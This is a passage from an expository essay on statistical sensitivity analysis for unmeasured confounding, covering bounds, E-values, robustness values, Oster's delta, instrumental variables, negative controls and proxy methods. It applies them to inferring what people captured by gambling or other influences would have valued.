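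The 27% comes from halving the odds of capture for everyone who would endorse A and doubling them for everyone who would reject it. Among the 800 resistant people, 480 endorse A and 320 do not, so the implied numbers of captured people are

480 × 0.125 = 60 who would endorse A,

320 × 0.5 = 160 who would reject it.

That makes 220 captured people, and 60 out of 220 is 27%. But only 200 people were captured, so this combination of odds is impossible. Sharp bounds require the totals to agree, both overall and within each group of people with the same measured traits.

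The difference is larger when measured traits are good predictors of what people value. In the case where leaving school early was associated with endorsing A, matching on it raised the estimate to 73%. With a lambda of 2, the earlier procedure gives a range of 41% to 92%, so the researcher would doubt that a majority endorses A. The sharp range is 52% to 87%, so a majority still endorses A at that strength. Dorn and Guo warn against this mistake of attributing a reversal to hidden bias when it came from loose bounds.

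Yet there is no majority in this example. The true figure is still 30%, well outside the sharp range. Among captured people who did not stay at school, 37% would have endorsed A. Among those who did, only 10% would have, compared with 53% of their matches, and that gap alone requires a lambda of 5.3. The sharp bounds are correct for a lambda of 2, but the hidden bias is stronger than that.

No amount of such data would have revealed the problem, because the data fit a lambda of 1 as well as they fit 5.3. A sensitivity analysis calculates what would follow from each strength of bias, but it does not determine which strength is right. The researcher's choice of strength matters more when the bounds are sharper, because sharper bounds are more likely to exclude the true value if the chosen strength is too low.

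Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. Zhao and colleagues allow for it by repeatedly resampling the data with replacement and finding the lowest and highest estimates that the assumed lambda permits in each new sample. Percentiles of these estimates give a confidence interval. Dorn and Guo use the same procedure with their narrower bounds, which rely on a model of how outcomes vary with measured traits. In large samples, a poor model makes these bounds too wide rather than too narrow. However, the bounds' statistical guarantees apply to continuous outcomes, not yes-or-no answers.

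### Hidden traits that are only loosely related to values

Lin, Fogarty and Xu (2026) point out in *Stochastic Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies* that the worst case behind gamma in the usual analysis assumes a hidden trait that lines up perfectly with the outcome. In every matched pair whose outcomes differ, the person with the higher outcome has the trait and the other does not. A real trait, such as a gene that makes a disease somewhat more likely, would rarely match the outcome so closely.

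Lin and colleagues therefore treat the hidden trait as partly random. In the simplest version, each person's probability of having the trait lies between g and 1 − g, where g is a second number. If g is 0, the method reduces to the usual one. If g is 0.1, then in the worst case one member of a matched pair has a 90% chance of having the trait and the other has a 10% chance. The most damaging arrangement, in which the first has the trait and the second doesn't, then occurs 81% of the time.

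This can make a result look much more robust. In a reanalysis of American survey data, Lin and colleagues compared 206 frequent binge drinkers with matched people who never binged. Under the usual method, the association between binge drinking and a combined measure of blood pressure stopped being significant at a gamma of 2.37. That threshold rose to 3.02 when g was 0.1 and to 4.86 when g was 0.2.

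Lin and colleagues designed the method to test for the absence of any effect, but the same reasoning applies to the majority in the example. For 50% of captured people to have endorsed A, the person who would reject it has to be the captured one in 60% of the matched pairs that disagree about A. With g at 0.1, the required gamma solves

0.81 × Γ / (1 + Γ) + 0.18 × 1/2 + 0.01 × 1 / (1 + Γ) = 0.60,

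which gives 1.67 instead of 1.5. To reach the true 30%, gamma would have to be about 5.5 instead of 3.5.

People who would reject A still have odds of capture 1.5 or 3.5 times as high as people who would endorse it. The larger figures are the effects a loosely related trait would need to have on capture to produce that difference.

Whether a positive g is reasonable depends on why people resist. If a gene affects both impulsiveness and saving, its relation to saving is probably loose, and a positive g makes sense. But if people resist a betting app because they want to save, the hidden trait is the value itself, so it corresponds perfectly to V(0) and g should be 0. Choosing a positive g in that case would make the majority look safer when selection into susceptibility is most worrying.

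### When a researcher estimates several values

A hidden trait can also bias some values more than others. Frazier, Heng and Zhou (2026), in *Confounding Heterogeneity in Multivariate Sensitivity Analysis for Observational Studies*, start from an earlier result by Rosenbaum and Jeffrey Silber that splits gamma into two parts. Consider a matched pair in which only one person has the hidden trait. Let a be the odds that this person is the captured one, and d the odds that this person is the one who would reject A, if the two disagree about it. Then

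Γ = (a·d + 1) / (a + d).

A trait with a = 2 and d = 4 gives a gamma of 9 / 6 = 1.5, just enough to remove the majority. As d grows, gamma approaches a. A gamma of 1.5 can therefore come from a trait that has a modest effect on capture and almost determines what people value, or from one that has a stronger effect on capture and a weaker link to values.

Suppose the researcher also wants to know whether captured people would have wanted more friends, and that 60% of their matches do. Love of risk might have a = 2 for capture and d = 4 for rejecting savings, but only d = 1.5 for not wanting more friends. For friendship, gamma is then 4 / 3.5 = 1.14, and the lower bound is 57%. This is still a majority, even though the same hidden trait puts the majority for saving in doubt.

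Different values may also be linked to different hidden traits. Suppose love of risk is linked to saving and loneliness is linked to friendship, and each trait doubles the odds of capture. In the worst case, the same people have both traits, and their odds of capture are four times as high. For saving, gamma rises to (4 × 4 + 1) / (4 + 4) = 2.1, and the lower bound falls from 50% to 41%, even though loneliness has no direct link to saving.

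Frazier and colleagues find that using a single gamma for all outcomes can understate how sensitive a conclusion is. Their tests check whether a treatment affected any of several outcomes, but the problem is at least as serious for someone who wants a full picture of a captured person's values. A therapist or an AI assistant would need to know the person's values about money, friends and work together. With one gamma for all three, they couldn't tell which estimates to rely on.

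## Judging how much hidden bias is plausible

In the population of 1,000, a gamma of 1.5 would be enough to remove the majority for saving. Whether hidden bias is that strong depends on who takes up betting and why. Researchers have argued over questions like this since the 1950s, when the dispute was about cigarettes.

### A gene that might have explained lung cancer

Early studies found that smokers died of lung cancer about nine times as often as non-smokers. The statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that smoking might be harmless and that some gene made people both inclined to smoke and prone to the disease. Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues (1959), in *Smoking and lung cancer*, replied that a hidden cause could explain the difference only if it were at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and that nobody had found or suggested such a cause.

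To see why, suppose that smoking has no effect and that the gene raises the risk of lung cancer from r₀ to r₁. If a share p₁ of smokers and a share p₀ of non-smokers carry it, the ratio of their risks is

[p₁r₁ + (1 − p₁)r₀] / [p₀r₁ + (1 − p₀)r₀].

This ratio is largest, at p₁ / p₀, when people without the gene never get lung cancer (r₀ = 0). If more than one in nine non-smokers carried the gene, the gene could not explain a ninefold difference even if every smoker had it. For heavy smokers the relative risk was about 60, as Zwahlen notes in a commentary on the 1959 paper, so the gene would have to be 60 times as common among them as among non-smokers.

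In 1964, E. Cuyler Hammond matched 36,975 smokers with non-smokers on age, religion, education, drinking, sleep and many other traits, and still found a ratio of 9.17 (95% confidence interval 5.04 to 18.28). Fisher was partly right about the gene. Zhang and Small describe a 2012 study that found that variants on chromosome 15 affect both smoking and, at a given level of smoking, lung cancer. But having two copies of the variant instead of none multiplied the odds of lung cancer by only 1.7. Even if every smoker had two copies and no non-smoker had any, the gene could explain a ratio of at most about 1.7.

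The same reasoning works for differences between percentages, which suit yes-or-no values better. A hidden yes-or-no trait can create a 10-point gap between two groups only if it is at least 10 points more common in one of them and changes the outcome by at least 10 points. *On the Origin of Risk Relativism* (Poole, 2010) gives an example in which differences rule out an explanation that ratios seemed to allow. In a 1959 study, 2.0% of smokers and 0.8% of non-smokers said that they very often felt like smashing things for no good reason. A bad temper was therefore 2.6 times as common among smokers, which was too little to explain lung cancer but seemed enough to explain heart disease, since smokers' death rate from it was only 1.7 times as high. But the gap in bad temper was only 1.2 percentage points, no larger than the gap in deaths from heart disease, so bad temper could not have been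 the explanation. Poole suspects that overlooking this delayed agreement that smoking causes heart disease.

### Vitamin C and the size of an effect

A large apparent effect may not be real. In 1976 Ewan Cameron and Linus Pauling compared 100 terminal cancer patients who took 10 grams of vitamin C a day with 1,000 patients who did not. The groups were similar in age, sex and type of tumour. Patients on vitamin C survived for an average of about 210 days, compared with about 50 for the others. The confidence interval for the difference was 100 to 220 days. By Zhang and Small's two-step method, hidden traits would have had to add at least 100 days for the interval to include zero, which seems a lot for people who would otherwise live for about 50.

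Randomized trials later found no benefit from vitamin C. William DeWys of the US National Cancer Institute had criticized the original comparison for not matching patients on disease stage or on where the cancer had spread. He also found evidence that doctors had judged the vitamin C patients terminally ill much earlier than the comparison patients. A patient judged terminally ill in March will survive longer after that judgment than a similar patient judged terminally ill in June, even if neither takes vitamin C.

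Weak associations can also be either real or due to bias. Zhang and Small describe a study in which pregnant women who drank two or three cups of coffee a day were 2.3 times as likely to have an underweight baby, though the interval started at 1.1. A trial that replaced coffee with decaf found no effect on birth weight. In another study, 31% of people who had lost a spouse or child in a car crash several years earlier could not shake off the blues, compared with 10% of their matches. The interval for that difference started at only 6 percentage points, but Zhang and Small find this result more believable than the coffee one because the study included only crashes for which the family's driver was not to blame, and people have little control over those.

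The same margin for hidden bias can be reassuring in one study and worthless in another. It is reassuring only if it exceeds the difference that probably existed between the groups beforehand, and judging that requires knowing how people came to be in each group and which traits the researchers measured.

### The E-value

Cornfield's argument sets a minimum for how common the hidden trait must be, but a real trait would also have a limited effect on the outcome. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, combine the two. If a hidden trait is at most x times as common in one group as in the other, and multiplies the risk of the outcome by at most y, the largest risk ratio it can create by itself is

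x·y / (x + y − 1).

The *E-value* is the strength needed if x and y are equal. Setting both to E and the expression to the observed risk ratio, RR, gives

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

In their main example, babies fed only on formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as babies fed only on breast milk. The researchers had adjusted for family income and the mother's education but not for smoking. The E-value is 3.9 + √(3.9 × 2.9) = 7.3, or 3.0 for the lower end of the confidence interval. If smoking were twice as common among mothers who used formula, and made such deaths four times as likely, it could account for a ratio of at most 8 / 5 = 1.6, which would leave a ratio of at least 3.9 / 1.6 = 2.4.

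The formula can also test whether an estimate would move to a value other than zero effect. In the population of 1,000, all the captured people reject saving, compared with 40% of resistant people, a ratio of 2.5 with an E-value of 4.4. But the majority for saving disappears if 50% of captured people would have rejected it anyway. That is only 1.25 times the rate among resistant people, which gives an E-value of 1.8.

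Critics object that the E-value is just the risk ratio in another form. It contains no information about which hidden traits exist or how strong they are, and it is so easy to calculate that researchers may rely on it instead of thinking about those traits. *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies* (Blum, Tan and Ioannidis, 2020) reviewed 87 articles that reported E-values and found that few concluded that confounding threatened their results. E-values were about as large in the articles that did not report a threat as in those that did. Only 34 of the 87 named a specific trait that might have been missing.

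In their reply, *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, VanderWeele and Mathur (2020) agree that no E-value counts as large in every field. They recommend naming the likely hidden traits and comparing the E-value with the strength of measured traits, or with earlier studies that did measure the missing one. They also concede that if several important traits are missing, even a large E-value provides little evidence. This seems a fair defence of the formula, but it means that judging how much hidden bias is plausible depends mostly on the comparison with other traits.

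### The robustness value

For studies that use regression, Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, propose a similar measure. It concerns the variation that measured traits leave unexplained, both in who receives the treatment and in the outcome. The *robustness value*, RV, is the share of each that a hidden trait would have to explain to cancel the estimate, if the two shares were equal. Cancellation requires RV² / (1 − RV) = f², which gives

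RV = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²).

Here f² is the estimate's squared t-value divided by its degrees of freedom (roughly the number of people in the study), so a reader can usually calculate it from a published table.

Comparing the 200 captured people with the 800 resistant ones gives an f² of 0.30 and a robustness value of 42%. To account for the whole 60-point fall, a hidden trait would have to explain 42% of the variation in who is captured and 42% of the remaining variation in who endorses saving. Cancelling only a sixth of the estimate would reduce the fall to 50 points, which is enough to remove the majority. That divides f² by 36 and lowers the robustness value to 8.7%.

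Cinelli and Hazlett judge whether 8.7% is a lot by comparing the hidden trait with a measured one. In their example, a survey from Darfur, people injured in attacks held more favourable attitudes to peace than other people. Bombers and militiamen mostly attacked whole villages without choosing among the inhabitants, except that the militia singled out women for sexual violence. It is therefore hard to think of a hidden trait that affected who was harmed within a village as much as being a woman did. If a trait that strong could not cancel the result, weaker ones could not either.

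Researchers had made such comparisons informally before, but Cinelli and Hazlett show that informal comparisons can mislead, because leaving out the hidden trait also distorts the apparent strength of the measured ones. Their formulas correct for this distortion but assume that the hidden trait is uncorrelated with the measured traits. Basu (2023), in *Covariate Benchmarking for Sensitivity Analysis*, objects that this assumption is rarely believable. Love of risk, for example, is surely related to age and sex. Basu also shows that without the assumption, the comparison no longer sets an upper limit on the hidden trait's strength.

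The robustness value doesn't depend on this assumption, so 8.7% remains correct. But Basu's criticism removes the usual way to judge whether 8.7% is plausible.

### Coefficient stability

Economists often consider an estimate more credible if it barely changes when they add measured traits to a regression. Allcott and colleagues used an informal version of this check for soda. In 2019 Emily Oster turned it into a formula that accounts for how well the added traits predict the outcome, since an estimate can also be stable because they predict it poorly. In the first example of leaving school early, the trait did not predict saving among resistant people, so matching left the estimate unchanged and still 30 points too high.

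Let β₁ be the estimated effect before adding the traits and β₂ the estimate afterwards. R²₁ and R²₂ are the shares of variation in the outcome that the two regressions explain, and R²max is the share that a regression with the hidden traits would explain. Oster's adjusted estimate is

β₂ + (β₂ − β₁) × (R²max − R²₂) / (R²₂ − R²₁).

Suppose gamblers save 30 percentage points less of a windfall than other people, and adjusting for age and schooling narrows the gap to 24 points and raises R² from 10% to 20%. A common rule of thumb multiplies the 20% by 1.3 to get an R²max of 26%. The estimate adjusted for hidden traits as well is then −24 + 6 × (6 / 10) = −20.4 points. If the hidden traits explained all the remaining variation, the estimate would be −24 + 6 × (80 / 10) = +24 points, and betting would appear to make people save more.

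The formula assumes that selection on hidden traits is as strong as selection on measured ones. Oster calls the ratio of the two *delta*, so equal selection means a delta of 1. Researchers commonly report the delta that would make the effect zero and treat a result as robust if that delta is above 1.

Masten and Poirier (2022), in *The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients*, found a serious problem with this practice. A single delta can be consistent with as many as three different effects, so as delta grows, the possible effect can jump from positive to negative without passing through zero. They prove that the delta needed to reverse an effect is never above 1, which means no result is robust by the usual standard.

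One of their examples is a study of 229 German towns, which found that people joined the Nazi Party at higher rates in towns with more clubs and associations. Bringing that effect to exactly zero would take a delta of −32, which seems impossibly strong, but turning it negative takes a delta of only 0.586.

The best defence is that many of the reversed effects are implausibly large, and Oster says researchers may be willing to assume a fairly small bias. Masten and Poirier extend the method to let researchers set a maximum bias. If the bias in the German study is at most twice the original estimate, reversing the effect takes a delta of 2.83 under the rule of thumb for R²max. But with the same limit and an R²max of 100%, a delta of 0.68 is enough, so the defence does not always work.

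Cinelli and Hazlett object to delta for a different reason. Delta compares the hidden trait's link to the treatment with its link to the outcome, each relative to a measured trait, which is not what its name suggests. A hidden trait has a delta of 1 whether its links to treatment and outcome are both ten times as strong as the measured trait's or both a tenth as strong.

Oster's method also requires the hidden traits to be uncorrelated with the measured ones. She addresses this by counting only the part of a hidden trait that the measured traits don't predict. Masten and Poirier reply that delta then depends on an unknown correlation, which makes it even harder to judge what value is reasonable.

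### Calibrating against a measured trait

*Calibration* means assuming that a hidden trait is no stronger than a particular measured one. Zhang and Small offer a simpler form of it and apply it to a study of American women who had lost a brother or sister while growing up. After adjustment for race, religion, parents' education and other traits, these women had 0.52 fewer years of education than other women (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.70).

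The study did not record whether the child who died had been disabled, which might have affected both the risk of death and the sister's schooling. Zhang and Small suggest comparing this with a measured trait, whether the mother had given birth as a teenager, which went with 0.23 fewer years of education. For a yes-or-no trait,

bias = (difference in how common the trait is) × (difference it makes to the outcome).

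The first factor cannot be more than 1. If having a disabled sibling affects education no more than a teenage birth does, the bias is at most 0.23 years, so at least 0.29 of the 0.52 years would remain.

Sampling error weakens this conclusion. The difference associated with a teenage birth could be as large as 0.38 years, while the difference associated with a sibling's death could be as small as 0.34. Using Catholic upbringing as the benchmark gives a clear result, because the intervals don't overlap. But nothing about religion makes it a better guide to the effect of disability. A researcher who tried several benchmarks and reported only the most favorable one could make many results look safe.

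Soriano and colleagues allow a similar comparison for lambda by splitting the bias into how unevenly a trait is distributed and how strongly it predicts the outcome. With either method, the researcher still has to argue that the yardstick is at least as strong as whatever was not measured.

### Why susceptibility is hard to calibrate

That argument is especially hard to make about captured people. Cornfield could rely on few traits being nine times as common in one large group as in another. But every captured person is susceptible and no resistant person is, so in a comparison of the two groups, the first factor in the bias is at its maximum of 1. The size of the bias then depends only on how much susceptible people's uninfluenced values differ from resistant people's.

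In the example where leaving school early predicts saving, matching on this trait gave an estimate of 73%, when the truth is 30%. Among resistant people, those who left school early endorse saving 27 percentage points more often than the others. A researcher who assumed that no hidden trait matters more than this would conclude that at least 46% of captured people would have endorsed saving, which is 16 points too high.

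Leaving school early is weakly related to values but very strongly related to capture, so calibrating on capture gives a different answer. If the influence has reached everyone, the odds of capture are 150 to 200 for people who left school early and 50 to 600 for the rest, a ratio of nine. Allowing a gamma of 9 gives a range of 26% to 96%, which includes the truth but is too wide to be of much use.

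The problem is likely to be worse when somebody aims the influence at susceptible people, as a betting firm might with its free offers. Among young men on low pay, the firm's software would pick out those with some further weakness, such as a habit of betting more after a loss. Matching on age and income leaves those differences in place. Cinelli and Hazlett recommend their comparison for cases where researchers can credibly claim to have measured the most important causes of the treatment or the outcome. An outside researcher who hasn't seen the firm's predictions can't claim that about the treatment.

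Similarly, in Oster's method, the most extreme estimates near a delta of 1 arise when the hidden trait and the measured traits together almost completely determine who gets the treatment. Economists can often dismiss this possibility, but not when everyone has been exposed to the influence, because susceptibility alone then determines who is captured.

### Yardsticks from experiments and twins

Errors that researchers have already observed are a better guide to how much hidden bias is plausible than the strength of the traits that happen to be in the data. In the Facebook study of shared links, adjusting for age and gender left an error eleven times as large as the correction it made, so using those two traits to judge the remaining bias would have allowed for far too little. Adjusting for everything in the data, including what people had shared before, left an error only about an eighth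 as large as the correction.

A researcher could use those ratios directly. Suppose that matching gamblers with other people on age and sex lowers the estimated share who would have saved a windfall from 62% to 60%. If the remaining error were eleven times as large as this correction and in the same direction, the true share would be 38%. That figure shouldn't be taken literally, because saving isn't much like sharing links, but it shows that a small correction for age and sex is no reason to expect a small remaining bias. The ratio should come from a study that matched on similar traits, and ideally from several, since it could vary a lot. Even then, such experiments measure the bias in who meets an influence, and the bias in who gives way to it could be larger.

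Twins can provide evidence about susceptibility itself. Suppose 60% of a group of gamblers' matches would save the windfall, but only 48% of the gamblers' identical twins who never took up betting would. The 12-point gap is an estimate of the bias from not matching on genes and upbringing, and it is large enough to turn the majority who would save into a minority. The usual weaknesses of co-twin comparisons apply, so the full bias could be larger or smaller.

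Studies that tested people before they used a drug suggest how large such gaps might be. People who later started smoking were already about 0.1 standard deviations more impatient than those who did not, and future cannabis users scored about 0.15 standard deviations lower on IQ tests. If people's inclination to save follows a bell curve and 60% of matches would save, gaps of these sizes would mean that 56% or 54% of the manipulated people would have saved without the influence. A gap of about 0.25 standard deviations would lower that share to half, and a gap of 0.78 would lower it to 30%, the true figure in the invented population.

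These are only rough guides to captured people's values, and a gap of 0.25 standard deviations seems quite possible for people with a serious gambling problem. A 60% majority among matches is therefore weak evidence about what most captured people would have wanted. If 90% of matches would save, most captured people would have wanted to save too, unless the gap were at least 1.28 standard deviations, more than eight times the gap found before cannabis use.

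## Designs that depend less on matching

Measured traits alone can rarely rule out a gap of 0.25 standard deviations between gamblers and their matches. Some designs can give the right answer despite such a gap because they replace unconfoundedness with another assumption, such as that chance decided who was exposed to the influence. Comparing twins solves only part of the problem, because it controls only for what the twins share. Like matching, all these designs estimate an average for a group, not the values of any one person.

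### Random exposure and subtraction

Suppose a researcher randomly assigns people to two groups of 1,000, each with the same make-up as the invented population, and exposes only the first group to an influence. In that group, the influence captures the 200 susceptible people, and 60% of the 800 who resist endorse saving. In the second group, 54% of all members endorse it. Because assignment was random, the second group should contain about as many resistant people as the first, with the same values, so the subtraction from the sandwich-shop example works here too.

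If p is the share of exposed people whom the influence captures, then

average V(0) of captured people = [unexposed average − (1 − p) × average of those who resisted] / p

= (0.54 − 0.8 × 0.60) / 0.2 = 0.30.

The researcher does not need to know why susceptible people differ from resistant ones, but must be able to tell which exposed people the influence captured. The influence must also not have reached the unexposed group, and exposure to it must not have changed resistant people's values.

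Random exposure is what economists call an *instrumental variable*. *Sharp Instrumental Variable Bounds under The Marginal Sensitivity Model* (Olivas-Martinez and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2026) gives the usual requirements. The instrument must be associated with the treatment (here, capture), be unrelated to the outcomes people would have with or without the treatment, and affect the outcome only through the treatment. If it also never prevents anyone from getting the treatment, researchers can estimate the average effect on *compliers*, the people who get the treatment only because of the instrument. In the example, 48% of the exposed group and 54% of the unexposed group endorse saving. Dividing this 6-point difference by 0.2 gives a 30-point fall among compliers, from 30% to zero.

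Olivas-Martinez and Tchetgen Tchetgen point out that compliers may not be the population a researcher set out to study. Here that population is the susceptible people, and the compliers are all of them unless some would find the influence by themselves. If a betting firm sends free bets to a random half of the population, and 80 of every 200 susceptible people would have opened an account anyway, comparing the two halves shows only what the other 120 would have wanted. If 48 of those 120 (40%) and 12 of the 80 (15%) would have saved, the estimate is 40%, although the figure for all 200 is 30%.

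The formula is also fragile. If exposure lowered endorsement among resistant people by 2 points, to 58%, the result would be

(0.54 − 0.8 × 0.58) / 0.2 = 38%.

There are four resistant people for every captured one, so a 2-point change among the resistant people becomes an 8-point error. At the recruitment workshops Eileen Barker studied, where about one person in ten joined, the same change among those who didn't join would cause an 18-point error. The error can also go in the opposite direction, because someone who sits through a recruiter's lectures and rejects them may leave more attached to their old views.

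Sampling error grows in the same way. With 1,000 people in each group, the 30% has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. Reducing that to 5 points would take about 17,500 people in each group.

Unlike a matched comparison, random exposure can also show how strong the hidden bias is. Lambda is the limit on how far hidden traits can shift the odds of capture. Apart from sampling error, an estimate of 30% in the experiment is possible only if lambda is at least 2.

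Olivas-Martinez and Tchetgen Tchetgen use this to combine the two methods, which helps when some people in both groups receive the treatment. In their invented trial, 30% of one group and 70% of the other are treated. The instrument alone allows an average effect from −12 to +48 percentage points, and a lambda of 1.6 alone allows −5 to +32. Combining them narrows the range to +13 to +29. The data also rule out any lambda below 1.375. The researchers apply the method to real data from Oregon's lottery for public health insurance, with emergency department use as the outcome.

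### Where chance already decides who is exposed

Researchers can't ethically give people heroin, or introduce them to a violent movement, to see who succumbs, but people are sometimes exposed to similar risks by chance. Patients who arrive at an emergency department don't usually choose their doctor, and some doctors prescribe opioids far more readily than others. *Opioid-Prescribing Patterns of Emergency Physicians and Risk of Long-Term Use* (Michael Barnett and colleagues, 2017) compared about 378,000 older Americans who had seen high- or low-prescribing doctors at the same hospitals. The high prescribers gave opioids to 24.1% of their patients and the low prescribers to 7.3%. Over the next year, 1.51% of the high prescribers' patients became long-term users, compared with 1.16% of the low prescribers' patients.

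This is good evidence that a prescription can start long-term use, though such use isn't always addiction. It would be a poor way to estimate V(0), since the compliers are only the 0.35% of patients who became long-term users because of the doctor they happened to see. Even if all 378,000 patients had answered a question about saving, the estimate for the compliers would have a margin of error of about ±90 points.

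Sports betting offers a natural experiment on a larger scale, because American states legalized it at different times after a Supreme Court decision in 2018. Scott Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Gambling Away Stability*, found that households saved less after legalization. States choose when to legalize, so the timing is not random, but a researcher could compare changes in states that legalized early and late. Betting also affects people who never bet, which is a bigger problem for the subtraction formula. For example, a woman whose husband has lost their savings may come to value saving more, or give up on it.

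For radicalization, the best-known example is probably David Yanagizawa-Drott's *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), about a Rwandan radio station that encouraged the 1994 genocide. Hills blocked its signal in some villages but not in others nearby. Yanagizawa-Drott estimated that the broadcasts accounted for about 10% of participation in the violence. But militia violence spread to neighbouring villages, so the broadcasts could affect villages without reception. Some listeners who took no part may also have come to hate their neighbours, and comparing participation rates would wrongly treat their views as unchanged.

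Persuasive systems are easier to study because a company can withhold a feature from randomly chosen users, as Facebook did with advertisements. Withholding a feature is also easier to defend than imposing one. Researchers can use bots to vary what an account sees, but bots have no values to measure. Even with human users, few may be captured during a trial. Guingrich and Graziano's trial of Replika was small and produced few regular users, so the subtraction formula would have a margin of error of more than 100 points.

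### Making people harder to sway

Goldin and Reck propose experiments that vary how easily an influence sways people rather than who is exposed to it, for example by putting some people under time pressure. They call anything that changes how easily people are swayed without changing what they prefer a *decision quality instrument*. Making some people memorize a ten-digit number before they choose might also qualify.

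They illustrate the idea with the company that asks to use its customers' data. In this version, a random half of the customers decide under conditions that make them harder to sway, such as simpler privacy controls.

| | Ordinary controls | Simpler controls |
|---|---|---|
| Share their data when they have to opt in | 40% | 45% |
| Share their data when they have to opt out | 65% | 50% |
| Would choose the same way under either rule | 75% | 95% |

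The simpler controls make another 20% of customers consistent. They also raise the proportion who consistently share their data from 40% to 45%. The share of the newly consistent customers who prefer to share is therefore

(45 − 40) / (95 − 75) = 25%.

The figure is 53% among customers who were already consistent. In this example, using them to represent the people the default sways would have made a minority look like a majority.

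The last 5% of customers follow the default even with the simpler controls, and the experiment gives no information about their preferences. Because they are only 5%, the answer for all customers must lie between 45% and 50%. With the ordinary controls alone, it could have been from 40% to 65%.

The calculation assumes that the simpler controls never make anyone easier to sway, and that the default only pulls people towards itself. It also assumes that the controls don't change anyone's preferences. Goldin and Reck suggest testing this last assumption by trying the controls where there is no default, where they should have no effect on what people choose.

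For capture, the instrument would be some form of protection. Suppose a betting site makes a random half of its new customers wait a week before their first deposit, and this protects 50 of every 200 susceptible people from capture. If the delayed group then has 25 more uncaptured people who endorse saving per 200 susceptible people, half of the 50 would have endorsed saving without betting. The other 150 are captured with or without the delay. In the invented population, only 35 of them, or 23%, would have endorsed saving, but a researcher couldn't learn this from the experiment. A clinician may most want to know the values of these 150 people. With several lengths of delay, a researcher could see whether the estimate falls as people become harder to protect, and extrapolate to the rest.

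This experiment is the easiest to justify, since every customer came to the site by choice and some get extra protection. An AI companion could similarly limit the length of conversations for randomly chosen new users. A warning would be a worse instrument than a delay, because learning the odds may change what someone thinks of betting even if he was never at risk. Talks against extremism in randomly chosen schools have the same drawback. They would also require an enormous study, because so few pupils would ever join a violent movement. None of these approaches helps a man who has been betting for twenty years, because the protection has to come before capture.

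### Checking facts that the influence could not have changed

Without randomization, a researcher can still run a placebo test. The best outcome to test is a *negative control outcome*, which the influence could not have affected but which shares the hidden causes of the outcome of interest. (A *negative control exposure* is one that could not have affected the outcome.) Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen (2010), in *Negative Controls*, popularized the term in epidemiology, borrowing the idea from laboratory scientists, who often repeat an experiment without its key ingredient.

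*Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* describes a study of flu vaccination in older people that shows how useful this can be. Vaccinated people went to hospital less often than unvaccinated people during the flu season. But the association was virtually the same before the season began, when there was no flu for the vaccine to prevent, so the vaccinated people were probably healthier to start with.

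Studies of friends can be checked in the same way, by testing whether a method finds influence on a trait that friends cannot pass on. In *Detecting implausible social network effects in acne, height, and headaches*, Ethan Cohen-Cole and Jason Fletcher (2008) found that methods that had seemed to show obesity spreading between friends also suggested that height spreads between teenage friends. A researcher who thinks that friends radicalize each other could run this check without exposing anyone to a radicalizing influence.

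Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, stress that the shared causes matter as much as the lack of an effect. For gamblers, having a savings account as a child is therefore probably a better control than primary school marks.

Even a well-chosen negative control can miss hidden differences. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, note that two biases may cancel out for the control but not for the main outcome, and that bias can be small for one and large for the other.

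If there is a difference, researchers may be able to use it to correct the estimate. Suppose the influence has reached everyone, and 35% of captured people had a childhood savings account, compared with 50% of resistant people. If researchers assume the same 15-point gap in V(0), the matched estimate falls from 60% to 45%. That is still too high, and there is no particular reason for the two gaps to be equal.

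Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen proposed a better method in 2013, the *control outcome calibration approach*. It starts from the resistant people, whose uninfluenced values the researcher can observe. Say that 70% of those who endorse saving had an account, compared with 20% of those who don't. If captured people follow the same pattern, then the share of them who would have endorsed saving is

(35 − 20) / (70 − 20) = 30%.

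As Penning de Vries and Groenwold explain, this requires that captured and uncaptured people with the same V(0) are equally likely to have had an account. The method therefore suits the case that matching handles worst, where people resist betting because they want to save. The estimate is biased if the account is related to capture in some other way. For example, parents who opened one may also have kept their children away from betting. If that reduced the figure for captured people from 35% to 30%, the estimate would fall to 20%. Random errors in people's answers about saving can also bias the estimate.

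Bots and colleagues also describe a method that uses many negative controls at once, developed by Martijn Schuemie and colleagues. Two of the Schuemie group's drug-safety studies used 37 and 67 drugs that were not thought to cause the outcome. The spread of the effects estimated for these drugs shows how large the bias in such a study tends to be. A gambling researcher could similarly compare gamblers and their matches on dozens of facts about their childhoods. But if wanting to save protects people from betting, the unmeasured difference in saving between the two groups may be much larger than their difference on a typical childhood fact.

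### Two signs of one hidden trait

*Proximal inference* uses two proxies, or imperfect signs, of a hidden trait to work out what adjusting for the trait itself would have shown. Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016) proved in *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder* that two proxies can be enough. *An Introduction to Proximal Causal Learning* (Tchetgen Tchetgen, Ying and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to treatments that change over time. They justify the method by arguing that the traits researchers measure are usually only proxies for whatever causes the bias.

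Suppose the hidden trait is love of risk, the first proxy is having played fantasy football as a teenager, and the second is having broken a bone as a child. The method then requires that

- among people with the same love of risk, capture is unrelated to V(0), and the influence has captured some people but not others;
- fantasy football is related to saving only through love of risk;
- broken bones are related to capture, and to fantasy football, only through love of risk;
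- both proxies vary with love of risk, and each has at least as many categories as it does.

Invented figures show how the calculation works:

| | Broke a bone | Endorse saving |
|---|---|---|
| Uninfluenced, played fantasy football | 32% | 55% |
| Uninfluenced, did not play | 24% | 65% |
| All uninfluenced people | 28% | 60% |
| Captured people | 52% | Unknown if uninfluenced |

Among uninfluenced people, the fantasy football players broke bones 8 points more often and endorse saving 10 points less often. If both differences come only from love of risk, each extra point of broken bones goes with 1.25 fewer points of saving. Captured people broke bones 24 points more often than uninfluenced people, so the estimate is

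60 − 1.25 × 24 = 30%.

The figures come from a population in which 80% of captured people and 20% of uninfluenced people love risk. Of those who love risk, 60% broke a bone and 20% would save. Of the rest, 20% broke a bone and 70% would save. Simply matching on broken bones would give an estimate of 56%, because many cautious people also broke a bone as children.

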